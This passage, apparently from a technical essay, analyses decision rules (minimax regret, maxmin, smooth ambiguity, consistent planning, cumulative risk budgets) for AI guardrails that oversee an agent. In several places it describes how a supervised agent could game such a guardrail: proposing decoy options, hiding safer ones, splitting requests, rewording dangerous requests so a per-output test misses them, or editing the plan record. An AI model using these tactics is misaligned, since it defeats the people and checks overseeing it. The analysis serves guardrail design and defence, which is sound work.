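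Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule for combining regrets that never rewards higher regret and ignores irrelevant options must be equivalent to averaging with fixed weights.

They also consider comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one. In the server example, this version chooses review whether or not the rebuild is among the options. It is harder to manipulate with one extreme option, though an agent could presumably still shift the median by submitting dozens of options.

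### When the agent supplies the options

Menu dependence becomes a security problem when the agent under supervision, rather than only a neutral designer, can add options to the menu. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the best under one scenario, someone can design a new option whose addition makes the rule choose the original one. They have in mind firms that propose projects to a public planner, but the server could use the same construction.

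Allowing the change is strictly the best action under M1, so the agent can use that model by also proposing a reckless overhaul worth 199 under M1 and −1,000 under M2 and M3. The largest regrets become 190 for allowing the change, 193.05 for review, 199 for blocking and 1,005.5 for the overhaul, so the guardrail allows the original change. The overhaul's average value is about −281, so a guardrail that averages would still choose review, and one that uses maxmin would still block.

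Letting the guardrail randomise makes the result worse. The mix that minimises the largest regret runs the overhaul about 16% of the time and otherwise sends the original change for review.

The guardrail could reject the claim that any option is worth 199 when an ordinary task is worth 10. But if it always picks a single action, it never runs the overhaul, so it never collects evidence against the claim. Removing dominated options doesn't help either. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that a dominated decoy can't change a minimax-regret choice, but the overhaul isn't dominated because it is the best option under M1.

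The agent can also distort the choice by withholding an option. Suppose it could install the new Python version alongside the old one, which has a value of 9 under every model. If the agent conceals this option, the largest regret for review appears to be 4, but its regret under M3 is actually 13.

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies this problem for a principal who must approve one of an agent's proposals or none. The paper measures regret against the best available project, even if the agent hid it. Suppose one project is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal, and another is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. If the principal always approves the first project, the agent hides the second when both are available, and the principal loses 1/2. A principal who always rejects the first project also loses 1/2 when it is the only one available.

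Random approval helps here if the agent may propose both projects. The principal approves the first with probability one half if the agent proposes it alone, and picks each with probability one half if the agent proposes both. The agent then loses nothing by revealing the second project, and the principal's regret is 1/4 in both cases. If the agent can make only one proposal but gets a payoff of at least 1/2 from every project, a similar scheme lowers the largest regret to 1/3. This is a better argument for randomising than the small gain in the server example, because the chance of rejection gives the agent a reason to be open.

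Their result assumes that the agent can propose only real projects, that the principal sees what each one is worth, and that no project is worse for the principal than rejecting everything. A guardrail can't count on these conditions. With actions worth −190 on the list, approving some at random to encourage openness risks large losses.

A safer solution is for somebody other than the agent to set the menu and the values in advance. The guardrail can still consider the agent's extra proposals if it measures every action's regret against a reference menu that those proposals can't change. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) provides the notation for this, with one menu for calculating regret and another for the available options, although it studies opportunities that a person has already passed up. Measured against the original three actions, the overhaul's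 largest regret is still 1,005.5, but the overhaul no longer changes the other actions' regrets, and the guardrail chooses review.

The reference menu should include safe alternatives that the designer can anticipate, such as installing the two versions side by side. The designer also has to specify what counts as one decision. Anderson and Zachary give an example of two identical projects. Each produces a loss of 3 if it goes ahead in scenario A, a loss of 4 if it doesn't go ahead in scenario B, and no loss otherwise. Both go ahead if they are considered separately, with a largest regret of 3 each. Only one goes ahead if they are considered together, because the largest regret is 4 for doing one, 6 for doing both and 8 for doing neither. Maxmin gives the same results in this example. An agent that can split or bundle requests may therefore be able to change the verdict under either rule.

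### Weighting the regrets by evidence

Under plain minimax regret, as under maxmin, a single very improbable model can determine the decision. The earlier example was a task worth 10 that is certain to cause harm under a one-in-a-billion model and harmless under the rest. The largest regrets are 990 for allowing the task, 44 for review and 10 for blocking, so the guardrail blocks it.

Halpern and Leung's weighted version gives each model a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most credible, and multiplies the model's regrets by it:

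score of action a = the largest, over models m, of (weight of m) × (regret of a under m)

The guardrail again picks the option with the lowest score. The stray model now contributes a regret of about one millionth to allowing the task, and the guardrail allows it.

After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are.

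| | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check the cupcakes | 5,001 | −4,999 |

The largest regret is 10,000 for continuing or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. Then a passer-by says truthfully that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this was 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis drops to about 0.39. Continuing now has a weighted regret of about 3,900 and checking still has 4,999, so the robot continues. If it updated each hypothesis separately and kept no weights, it would learn nothing from the passer-by, because the number of broken cupcakes would still be one under the first hypothesis and ten under the second.

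The same procedure can apply to the server, with regret measured separately for each model. If all three models start with a weight of 1, the guardrail stops requesting reviews after 66 harmless, unreviewed changes on similar servers. M3 stops affecting the decision well before then, and the delay comes from distinguishing M1 from M2. An averaging guardrail that starts with equal weights also stops after 66. If the only evidence comes from reviewed changes, where the reviewer prevents most of the harm, the weighted rule needs about 1,310 changes.

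The starting weights make a large difference. If they are proportional to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted rule allows the change after 11 harmless ones, whereas averaging allows it only after 18. This is because averaging adds up the expected losses from M2 and M3, while the weighted rule counts only the larger. The weighted rule can therefore be less cautious than the Bayesian averaging it replaces, even though it was designed for ambiguity.

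Halpern and Leung warn that this way of updating is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable. This is a serious restriction for a guardrail, because an agent that learns what gets approved may start making different kinds of requests, and the old record would then give M3 too little weight. If the process is stable, the weighted rule's choices come to match those of averaging as evidence accumulates. Like the plain version, the weighted rule can also reverse plans it selected earlier.

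### Whether harm and lost benefit share a scale

The argument for minimax regret is that a guardrail should take into account the harm of needless blocking. If M1 is correct, blocking the server change leaves the task undone for no good reason, and people tend to switch off tools that do this often. Minimax regret counts that loss without requiring an estimate of how probable M1 is.

The objection to minimising the largest regret is that it puts lost benefit and harm on one scale. It compares a regret of 9 for blocking, which is an unfinished task, with a regret of 4 for review, which includes a 1% chance of serious harm. Averaging, maxmin and the other rules combine the two in a single value too, but regret also counts a benefit that nobody received as a loss, which can then outweigh harm to somebody else. If the harm falls on a third party who gains nothing from the task, letting the lost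 benefit outweigh it needs a justification that the formula doesn't provide.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue against judging all options on a single scale. Preferences are incomplete when a person can't rank two options but isn't indifferent between them. In one of their examples, a shop assistant weighs the cost of a refund against whether it follows company policy. If training data always requires a choice, people may pick different options on different days, and an AI system that learns from those choices will wrongly treat the conflict as error. Benavoli and colleagues propose learning several utility functions and rejecting an option only if another beats it on all of them.

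In the server example, allowing the change could bring the most benefit and the most harm, blocking it the least of both, and review falls in between. If benefit and harm are measured on separate scales, no option beats another on both, so the guardrail can't decide by itself. It could refer such cases to a person. That acknowledges the conflict between benefit and harm, but almost every useful action carries some risk, so the guardrail would refer nearly everything.

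Their other proposal is a lexical ordering, in which one consideration takes priority and the next only breaks ties. A utility is non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. Benavoli and colleagues apply this to shutdown instructions. If an AI system adds the value of obeying the instruction to the value of its task, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. Giving the instruction lexical priority prevents this, and the system can still weigh ordinary considerations within its task.

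They make this argument only for shutdown instructions. It would not extend well to harm in general, because an instruction either applies or doesn't, whereas the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero. A guardrail that always put a lower probability of harm first would block the server change even if the highest credible estimate of that probability were one in a billion.

A limit on harm avoids that result. The guardrail first removes every action whose harm probability exceeds the limit under at least one credible model, then minimises regret over lost benefit among the rest. With a limit of 0.05, allowing the change is removed because its harm probability is 0.2 under M3, while review stays at 0.01. The guardrail then chooses review over blocking, because review completes the task at a net value of 6 and blocking completes nothing. With a limit of 0.005, only blocking remains. The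 overhaul is removed if its harm probability exceeds the limit under M2 or M3, however large its claimed benefit. But the guardrail ignores differences in harm below the limit, and a limit of 0.05 removes an action at 0.051 while keeping one at 0.049.

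## When a guardrail overturns its own plan, and how to prevent it

So far the guardrail has judged each action once, with all its evidence in hand. But agents usually work in steps and look at the result of each before taking the next, so a guardrail that approved a plan at the start has to judge the rest of it again at every step. If a plan has the highest average value at the start and the guardrail updates its weights by Bayes' rule, the rest of the plan will still have the highest average value after any result to which the guardrail had given some probability. A guardrail that uses one of the four alternatives to averaging can approve a plan and later overturn it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

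### One fault and two safeguards

Suppose a service has a fault, and the cause is R, B or G. R has a probability of 1/3, B has an unknown probability x between 0 and 2/3, and G has the rest. Each value of x is a credible model. The agent can install safeguard 1, which works if the cause is R or G, or safeguard 2, which works if it is B or G. Success is worth 10 and failure 0. A test will then show whether the cause is G, and the guardrail can still change safeguards after seeing the result. Bastianello and colleagues use the same numbers for a choice between two climate policies.

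Before the test, safeguard 2 has a 2/3 chance of working whatever x is, so it is worth 6.67 under every model. Safeguard 1 has a 1 − x chance of working, so it is worth between 3.33 and 10. A maxmin guardrail chooses safeguard 2.

If the test shows G, both safeguards work and the choice doesn't matter. If it shows "not G", the probability of R becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + x), which lies between 1/3 and 1. Safeguard 1 is then worth between 3.33 and 10, and safeguard 2 between 0 and 6.67, so the maxmin guardrail switches to safeguard 1. It began with safeguard 2 even though it was predictable before the test that neither result would give it a reason to keep that choice.

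Under any single model, the same safeguard is better before the test and after "not G". It is safeguard 1 if x is below 1/3 and safeguard 2 if x is above 1/3. The switch therefore comes from how the rule combines the models. Safeguard 2 covers both B and G, so before the test its probability of working is 2/3, however that probability is divided between them. Once the test excludes G, safeguard 2's probability of working depends heavily on how much of the 2/3 belonged to B.

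The other rules can also make the guardrail reverse its plan. Under alpha-maxmin, safeguard 1 scores 10 − 6.67 × alpha before the test and safeguard 2 scores 6.67, so the guardrail initially chooses safeguard 2 if alpha is above 1/2. After "not G", safeguard 1 leads by 3.33 at every alpha. For smooth ambiguity, let phi be the square root and put equal weights on x = 0 and x = 2/3. The result "not G" has a probability of 1/3 under the first model and 1 under the second, so it changes the weights to 1/4 and 3/4. Under minimax regret, the two safeguards tie before the test, so suppose safeguard 2 also saves 0.5 in running costs.

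| | Safeguard 1 before | Safeguard 2 before | Safeguard 1 after "not G" | Safeguard 2 after "not G" | Saving on safeguard 2 that would prevent the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 6.67 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 | none needed |
| Maxmin | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha = 0.75 | 5.00 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Smooth ambiguity, square root | 6.22 | 6.67 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 0.42 |
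| Largest regret, with the saving of 0.5 (lower is better) | 3.83 | 2.83 | 3.83 | 9.50 | 3.33 |

With this mild phi, the smooth rule reverses only when the two safeguards are close, and a saving of 0.42 on safeguard 2 is enough to prevent the reversal. Under the other three rules, preventing it takes a saving of 3.33, a third of the value of success.

A reversal can waste resources. If changing safeguards lowers the payoff by 1, the maxmin guardrail still switches after "not G", because the worst value is 2.33 if it switches and 0 if it doesn't. It ends up with 9 if the cause is R, −1 if B and 10 if G. Installing safeguard 1 at the start would have given 10, 0 and 10, so the guardrail's overall behaviour is dominated. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attack ambiguity-averse rules partly on these grounds. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*,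 defends the rules but agrees that people should foresee their own later choices when they plan.

### Two requirements that conflict

Two intuitive principles seem to rule out overturning a plan this way, but a guardrail that uses maxmin can't always satisfy both. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later step. Consequentialism requires the guardrail to judge its remaining options only by what can still happen.

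To see why, imagine a second server with the same fault, where neither safeguard works against G. Safeguard 1 covers only R and is worth 3.33, and safeguard 2 covers only B and may be worth 0. The maxmin guardrail plans to use safeguard 1 on this server, but it planned to use safeguard 2 on the first. If the test then shows "not G" on both, the two servers have the same remaining causes, options and values. A consequentialist guardrail must then make the same choice on both, so it must overturn one of its plans.

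Switching to maximum-likelihood updating doesn't solve this. The calculation above kept every model and updated each one by Bayes' rule. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, contrasts this with maximum-likelihood updating, which first discards every model except those that gave the observed result its highest probability. After "not G", only x = 2/3 remains, which makes safeguard 2 worth 6.67 and safeguard 1 worth 3.33. The guardrail therefore keeps its plan on the first server but overturns its plan on the second.

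Cheng also proposes a family of rules in between, which shrink the set of models part of the way towards the most likely ones. Here they raise the lowest credible x from 0 towards 2/3. The guardrail overturns its plan on the first server if the shrinkage is less than a quarter and on the second if it is more, while at exactly a quarter the safeguards tie.

In 1993 Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved a general result of this kind. As Halpern and Leung summarise it, under a few basic axioms only a decision-maker with Bayesian beliefs can avoid reversals. The conflict comes from Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the result that both safeguards share if the cause is G should not affect the choice between them. Siniscalchi explains that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to this principle plus Savage's way of updating. Anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices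 violates the principle, and so has to give up at least part of either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

Siniscalchi describes the options as a choice of two out of three: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full freedom in how to treat ambiguity. One can also have a little of each. The remedies below differ mainly in which of the three they give up.

### Enlarging the credible set

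Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept consequentialism and restricted the credible set instead. In 2003 they proved that maxmin is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of one model's probabilities for the next result with other models' predictions for what follows. Methods for robust planning over many steps rely on the same condition.

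The three-cause set isn't rectangular. G is impossible when x = 2/3, and B is impossible when x = 0, so in that second case a cause other than G must be R. A rectangular set must also include the combination of these two, in which the cause is certainly R. Under that combination safeguard 2 is worth 0, while the worst value of safeguard 1 over the whole rectangular set is still 3.33. With this set, the guardrail chooses safeguard 1 before the test and keeps it afterwards.

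Enlarging the set achieves consistency, but it has serious drawbacks. The worst value of safeguard 2 drops from 6.67 to 0, even though the safeguard has a 2/3 chance of working in every original model. The probability of R is exactly 1/3 in every original model, but can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1 in the enlarged set.

Bastianello and colleagues extend the example with an option that, for the service, would be a safeguard covering only R. Every original model values it at 3.33, half the value of safeguard 2. On the enlarged set, its worst value is 1.11 and safeguard 2's is 0, so the guardrail prefers it even though every original model ranks safeguard 2 higher. They accept this and say that it reflects an increase in ambiguity, because the test separates causes that the original models treated together. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who hold that dynamic consistency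 is compelling only for choices that ambiguity doesn't affect. The view of Ghirardato and colleagues seems more reasonable for a guardrail, since a diagnostic test doesn't make safeguard 2 any less likely to work.

How much the set has to be enlarged depends on the test. If the test showed whether the cause is R, the original set would already be rectangular, because the models all give R the same probability and cover every way of dividing the rest between B and G. A designer who wants a rectangular set therefore has to know in advance what the guardrail will learn and in what order, which is hard when the agent decides which tests to run.

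*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives another case in which the enlargement changes a decision. A regulator has to decide whether to approve a policy for one population after a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect in the target population differs from it by at most 1. The target effect is zero on average under each of the regulator's priors. The study gives the correct sign with probability p.

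Approving the policy whatever the study shows has an expected effect of zero under every prior. But if the regulator takes the worst case separately after each result and then averages, the expected loss from that plan is 2p − 1, or 0.8 when p is 0.9. A regulator who breaks ties in favour of approval would now reject the policy, and a more accurate study makes approval look worse. This happens because taking the worst case after each result implicitly adds beliefs the regulator had excluded, under which the average effect isn't zero.

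Lim advises judging the worst case after the data only if this adds no new beliefs about the quantity that matters. Roughly, this requires that the models disagree only about matters the data can't settle, and that their beliefs about one possible case place no limit on their beliefs about another. The three-cause models fail the first requirement because they disagree about G, which the test settles.

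### Why alpha-maxmin needs more than this

A rectangular set makes the worst value and the best value each consistent over time, but not a blend of the two. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (Huang and Yu, 2021) cites two earlier demonstrations of this, one in a simple two-period model.

The enlarged three-cause set shows how a guardrail can overturn its own plan. In this example, alpha is 0.5, and if the test shows "not G", the guardrail can hand the fault over to a person for a guaranteed value of 6. If the cause is G, either safeguard works and the result is worth 10.

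| | Lowest value | Highest value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test: keep safeguard 1 | 3.33 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Before the test: hand over if "not G" | 6 | 8.67 | 7.33 |
| After "not G": keep safeguard 1 | 3.33 | 10 | 6.67 |
| After "not G": hand over | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The guardrail plans to hand over but then keeps the safeguard. Before the test, the best case for handing over is one in which G has a probability of 2/3 and the person is seldom needed, so the best-case half of the score gives little weight to what happens after "not G". Once the test returns "not G", the score depends only on what happens after that result. Maxmin would favor handing over both before and after the test, because it uses only the lowest values.

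### Carrying forward what can no longer happen

The opposite remedy, which Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed in 2007, leaves the credible set alone and gives up consequentialism. Decision-makers' later preferences may then depend on the whole decision problem and on the original plan, including parts that can no longer happen. This preserves dynamic consistency without restricting their attitude to ambiguity.

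Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research for agents whose models can't fully describe the world, does something similar with an explicit bookkeeping rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Their agent stores each model as a probability distribution with a scale factor lambda and an offset b, and values a plan under that model as

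lambda × (expected value of the plan) + b

The agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across the agent's models. When an observation excludes some outcomes, the agent removes their probability from the distribution without scaling up the rest. It then adds to b the value those outcomes would have contributed. Rescaling the whole set at the end doesn't change how the plans rank.

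On the first server, a model with a given x assigns G a probability of 2/3 − x. Both safeguards are worth 10 if G holds, so the offset after "not G" is 10 × (2/3 − x). Safeguard 2 is worth 10x plus this offset, or 6.67 for every x. Safeguard 1 is worth 3.33 plus the offset, for a total that can be as low as 3.33. The guardrail keeps safeguard 2, and the scores are the same as before the test.

On the second server, neither safeguard works against G, so the offset is 0 and the guardrail uses safeguard 1. Two operators with the same remaining problem get different safeguards because of a cause that the test has ruled out on both servers.

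Al-Najjar and Weinstein develop this point with an example about sunk costs, which can be adapted to the servers. Suppose that, before the test, the owner of the second server can buy a patch that makes both safeguards work against G. If the test then shows "not G", the patch is useless and the money is gone. Yet a dynamically consistent guardrail keeps safeguard 2 if the owner bought the patch and uses safeguard 1 otherwise. Economists usually teach that a past expense with no bearing on the future should not affect a choice.

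They also complain that such a decision-maker distorts its beliefs to protect an old plan. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about dropping consequentialism but rejects this complaint, because the approach is designed to allow dependence on the earlier plan.

A designer could get the same result in this example by locking the plan so the guardrail can't reconsider it. But a locked plan provides no way to evaluate an option that turns up later, while the offsets let the guardrail rank that option against the rest. To use the offsets, the guardrail needs a record of its earlier plan and of the values it expected under every excluded outcome, and the agent must not be able to edit that record.

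### Applying smooth ambiguity one step at a time

In 2009, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji extended the smooth ambiguity rule to sequences of choices by making it recursive. The guardrail first calculates the score it would have after each possible test result. It then treats those scores as the values of the results and applies the rule again to score its present options. Its present ranking can't conflict with the later scores because it is calculated from them.

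With the square-root phi, safeguard 1 scores 4.67 after "not G" and safeguard 2 scores 3.75. Both score 10 after "G". Applying the rule to these scores gives pre-test values of 6.32 for safeguard 1 and 5.64 for safeguard 2, so the guardrail chooses safeguard 1 and does not switch after the test.

Safeguard 2 again loses value that it has under every model, but it loses only 1.03, compared with 6.67 under maxmin on the rectangular set. The timing of the information causes the entire loss. Without the test, safeguard 2 scores 6.67 and ranks first. With a test scheduled, the recursive guardrail still ranks safeguard 1 higher, even if nobody may act on the result.

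The recursion also limits the shape of phi. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) study recursive rules for rewards received over many periods. They require the rules to be monotonic, meaning that a plan ranks at least as high as another if its total discounted value is at least as high in every state. They prove that adding the same amount to every outcome must then raise the score by exactly that amount. The exponential phi has this property but the square root doesn't, so a guardrail that uses the square root recursively will sometimes rank a plan below another that yields no more in any state. Marinacci and colleagues also cite a matching result for recursive smooth ambiguity by Savochkin and others (2025).

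Their paper gives a test for any rule. The designer scores a whole plan at once, then scores it step by step as above. If some one-step rule always reproduces the whole-plan score, there will be no reversals. For ordinary averages this condition is the law of iterated expectations, and for maxmin it reduces to requiring a rectangular set.

An exponential phi keeps the guardrail from overturning its plan only if its beliefs are also consistent over time. With lambda at 0.1 and equal weights on the two extreme models, safeguard 2 scores 6.67 as a whole plan and 6.20 step by step. A guardrail that uses the whole-plan score chooses safeguard 2, then abandons it after "not G", when safeguard 1 scores 4.63 and safeguard 2 scores 4.54.

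### Planning backwards

A guardrail can also plan around the fact that its later judgement will differ. It starts from the last decision, works out what it will choose there, and rules out any plan that requires a different choice. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this method, now called consistent planning, in the 1950s for people who know they will change their minds. Consistent planning keeps consequentialism and allows any attitude to ambiguity.

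Before the test, the maxmin guardrail predicts that it will use safeguard 1 if the result is "not G". It can't count on itself to follow a plan to keep safeguard 2, so it installs safeguard 1 from the start, with a worst value of 3.33. This at least avoids the loss from switching later.

But if the guardrail can skip the test, it will. Without the test, it has no reason to switch from safeguard 2, whose worst value is 6.67, so it would give up as much as 3.33 to avoid a free test result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this information aversion and consider it absurd.

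Siniscalchi replies that the guardrail avoids the test to keep its commitment to the plan, not to avoid the information itself. If it could bind itself to safeguard 2 before the test, the plan would be worth 6.67 with or without the result. The information still has a positive value of its own, which the guardrail weighs against the value of commitment.

The reply explains the arithmetic convincingly. It also suggests the problem is less serious for software than for people, because a designer can make a program stick to a plan. But someone then has to decide whether the guardrail's earlier or later judgement should prevail, and people usually run a diagnostic test so that the later one will. A safety check that skips diagnostics to protect its plans would be hard to justify to the people who rely on it. A designer could make tests compulsory, but the guardrail would then settle for safeguard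 1.

For alpha-maxmin, a rectangular set isn't enough, so planning backwards may be the most practical remedy. Huang and Yu apply it to problems where an agent decides when to stop, such as when to invest. To find a stopping policy that no future self has a reason to abandon, they start from any policy and repeatedly revise it to be the best response to what the later selves would do. They prove that, for a broad class of randomly moving quantities, these revisions settle on such a policy.

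A problem can have several stable policies, so the agent also needs a way to choose between them. In Huang and Yu's investment example, a more ambiguity-averse agent is more eager to stop, because stopping takes it out of the uncertain situation. If stopping means blocking the AI that a guardrail oversees, a more ambiguity-averse guardrail would presumably be more eager to block.

### Regret and options already given up

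With minimax regret, the guardrail also has to decide which options to measure regret against, because some of the options it had at the start will no longer be available later. Halpern and Leung ask whether these forgone options should stay in the comparison, and they explain procrastination as a result of leaving them out.

A student has an exam in two days and can study both days, play and then study, or play both days. The figures below are one set that meets the example's conditions.

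| | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day 1 | Largest regret on day 2, forgone plan left out | Largest regret on day 2, forgone plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9 | 0 | 7 | not available | not available |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

On the first day the student decides to play now and study tomorrow. By the second day it is too late to study on both days. If the student drops that plan from the comparison, the best available result for a hard exam falls from 9 to 4, so playing again looks less bad and the student plays. If the student keeps it in the comparison, the regrets are the same as on the first day and the student studies. A guardrail that weighs a tedious security review against getting on with the task could put off the review in the same way.

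Halpern and Leung prove that keeping the menu fixed prevents all such reversals as long as the decision-maker learns nothing new. When new information arrives, a fixed menu is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In the example with two safeguards, the guardrail reverses its plan after the test even though both safeguards remain available.

Preventing reversals under learning also requires a condition on beliefs much like rectangularity. On the enlarged three-cause set, the largest regret is 9.5 for keeping safeguard 2 after "not G" and 3.83 for switching, both before and after the test. The guardrail therefore plans from the beginning to switch. Enlarging the set has a drawback similar to the one under maxmin, since the largest regret from keeping safeguard 2 was only about 3.2 on the original set.

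This is consistent with Epstein and Le Breton's theorem because minimax regret violates one of the theorem's axioms, which requires that a preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the size of the prizes. In Halpern and Leung's counterexample, two bets have the same largest regret, 15, when the prizes are 10 and 7, so minimax regret is indifferent between them. When the prizes are 20 and 1, the largest regrets are 16.5 and 16, so it prefers the second bet.

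If the agent can add options to the menu, it could propose an extravagant one and let it expire, and the guardrail would still measure regret against it. The reference menu suggested earlier prevents this and keeps the comparison constant, as Halpern and Leung's result requires.

Lim and Park study the problem in statistics, where a rule chosen in advance assigns an action to every possible set of data. They ask whether a reasonable person would still follow a minimax-regret rule after seeing the data. They prove that the rule's action is then the best one for a Bayesian who started with Nature's weights from the game described earlier. If updating those weights on the data produces absurd beliefs, few people will want to follow the rule.

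They illustrate this with a choice between two medical treatments, adapted from Stoye. The old treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule picks the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number. That number is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule picks the old treatment. Every set of weights that justifies this choice puts all the weight on world models in which the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, in one direction or the other. In the data, they differ by 44 points.

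The example is a little unfair, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigned each patient to a treatment, which would almost never produce a split of 1,000 to 100. But Lim and Park found milder cases in a real experiment on 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of the men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered all of them a job-matching service for their wives. In one subgroup, 23% of the 30 informed men signed up, compared with 6% of the 16 others. A conventional test at the 5% level favours giving the information, but the minimax-regret rule favours withholding it. The same disagreement appeared in 18 overlapping subgroups, although in 16 of them the evidence passed the test only at the 10% level.

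Lim and Park propose a family of criteria that can't lead a decision-maker to reverse its own plan. The decision-maker assigns a single probability to each possible set of data, applies maxmin or minimax regret separately after each one, and averages the results. They also give axioms that characterise both versions.

With a probability of 1/3 for G, the maxmin version scores safeguard 1 at 5.56 and safeguard 2 at 3.33, so the guardrail chooses safeguard 1 and keeps it. But this approach requires a definite probability for G, and the lack of one was the original problem. It suits a designer who has long records of how often a test comes back positive but little idea of what causes the remaining faults.

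### Whether reversals discredit the rules

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person who made it would not regret it after seeing a full analysis, with no new information. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look sensible in isolation but fail this test, because anyone who accepts them must also accept sunk-cost reasoning, information aversion or dominated choices, and ought to find that embarrassing. They think people develop the habit of choosing this way in situations where someone else may be manipulating the odds, then misapply it to urns. They accept ambiguity aversion as rational against real manipulation, so their critique is weaker for a guardrail whose agent may be trying to mislead it. The critique covers ambiguity-averse rules such as maxmin and smooth ambiguity, but they explicitly leave minimax regret aside.

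Siniscalchi accepts their test of rationality and uses it against them. If someone has considered all these consequences and still stands by a choice, a critic who finds it embarrassing is only reporting a personal preference. That is a fair defense of a person's own choices, but a guardrail acts for other people. The test for a guardrail is therefore whether those responsible for it would stand by a reversal when an auditor shows it to them. Many probably wouldn't if the reversal had cost money and achieved nothing.

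Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, suggests that the argument could be reversed. If ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties over time may be real features of acting under ambiguity, and people may have to get used to them. Nehring nevertheless agrees that existing theories fail to show why ambiguity aversion would be rational. His alternative starts from incomplete preferences, where one option counts as better only if every reasonable prior agrees. Updating each prior separately then causes no reversals. Neither safeguard beats the other under every value of x, either before the test or after "not G".

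A guardrail still needs a way to choose between options that the priors leave unranked. Nehring argues that the choice should be robust, and that robustness depends on the whole menu. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Any one faith may look more attractive than a secular life, but the evidence for all the faiths is alike, so picking one is no better founded than drawing one at random. With more than twenty faiths, a random draw is worse than the secular life whether or not any of the gods exists.

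Incomplete preferences also suggest a simple rule: once a guardrail has approved a plan, it should change the plan only if the change is better under every credible model, after subtracting any loss from switching. In the example, the guardrail keeps safeguard 2 after "not G", because safeguard 2 is still better if x is above 1/3. It would switch if further evidence ruled out those values. The rule isn't consequentialist, because a guardrail that had started with safeguard 1 would keep it in the same circumstances. The rule prevents switches that would be wasteful under even one credible model, but it can also leave in place a safeguard that has no chance of working under one of them.

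## Limiting harm over a whole run

A guardrail that never overturns its own plans can still approve a run that is far too dangerous, because it may approve each step separately without adding up the risks. If each of 25 independent steps has a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. The same effect occurred in the exploding bandit, even with the guardrail that used the true theory. Keeping the total risk of 25 equally risky steps at 0.01 requires a limit of about 0.0004 per step.

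The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore has two thresholds. One applies to a single release and triggers the log-odds test. The other limits how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding everything. Even if the first threshold is low, the deployment can exceed the second. If each release raised the log-odds by 0.1 and these increases added up, a hundred releases would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%.

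One example from Bengio and colleagues is a mental-health chatbot that harms its users gradually, over many turns. They argue that a flawed predictor would have to misjudge thousands of those turns in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. But if each turn really adds only a little risk, an accurate predictor will pass them all. They cover this case with a separate assumption that the deployment stays within the overall limit when the predictions are accurate, and they say somebody has to check or assume this for each deployment.

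They also suggest dividing the overall limit among the releases, but only after someone has worked out how the individual increases combine. They leave open whether the budget should reset after each episode, accumulate, or follow a changing schedule.

The rises in log-odds from individual outputs may not add up to the rise over the whole run. The log-odds test assumes that the rule for all other outputs stays the same. Suppose an agent asks for the same dangerous instructions three times in different words, and any one answer is enough to cause harm. If the other two answers are predicted to go out anyway, withholding one makes no difference, so the test finds no added risk from any of them and all three pass. Comparing the release of each output with withholding it and all later outputs would catch the first answer. For a fixed sequence in which nobody learns anything along the way, the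 changes measured this way add up to the total change.

### Keeping a running total

Probabilities are easier to add than log-odds. Even if the steps are not independent, the chance of at least one harmful step is never more than the sum of the steps' harm probabilities, each estimated from what has happened so far. A guardrail can therefore keep a running total and refuse any action that would take it over the budget. In the server example, an unreviewed change adds 0.0236 on average, which exceeds a 1% budget by itself. A reviewed change adds about 0.0012, so the budget covers eight of them. A guardrail that uses the highest credible estimate adds 0.01 for each reviewed change and can allow only one.

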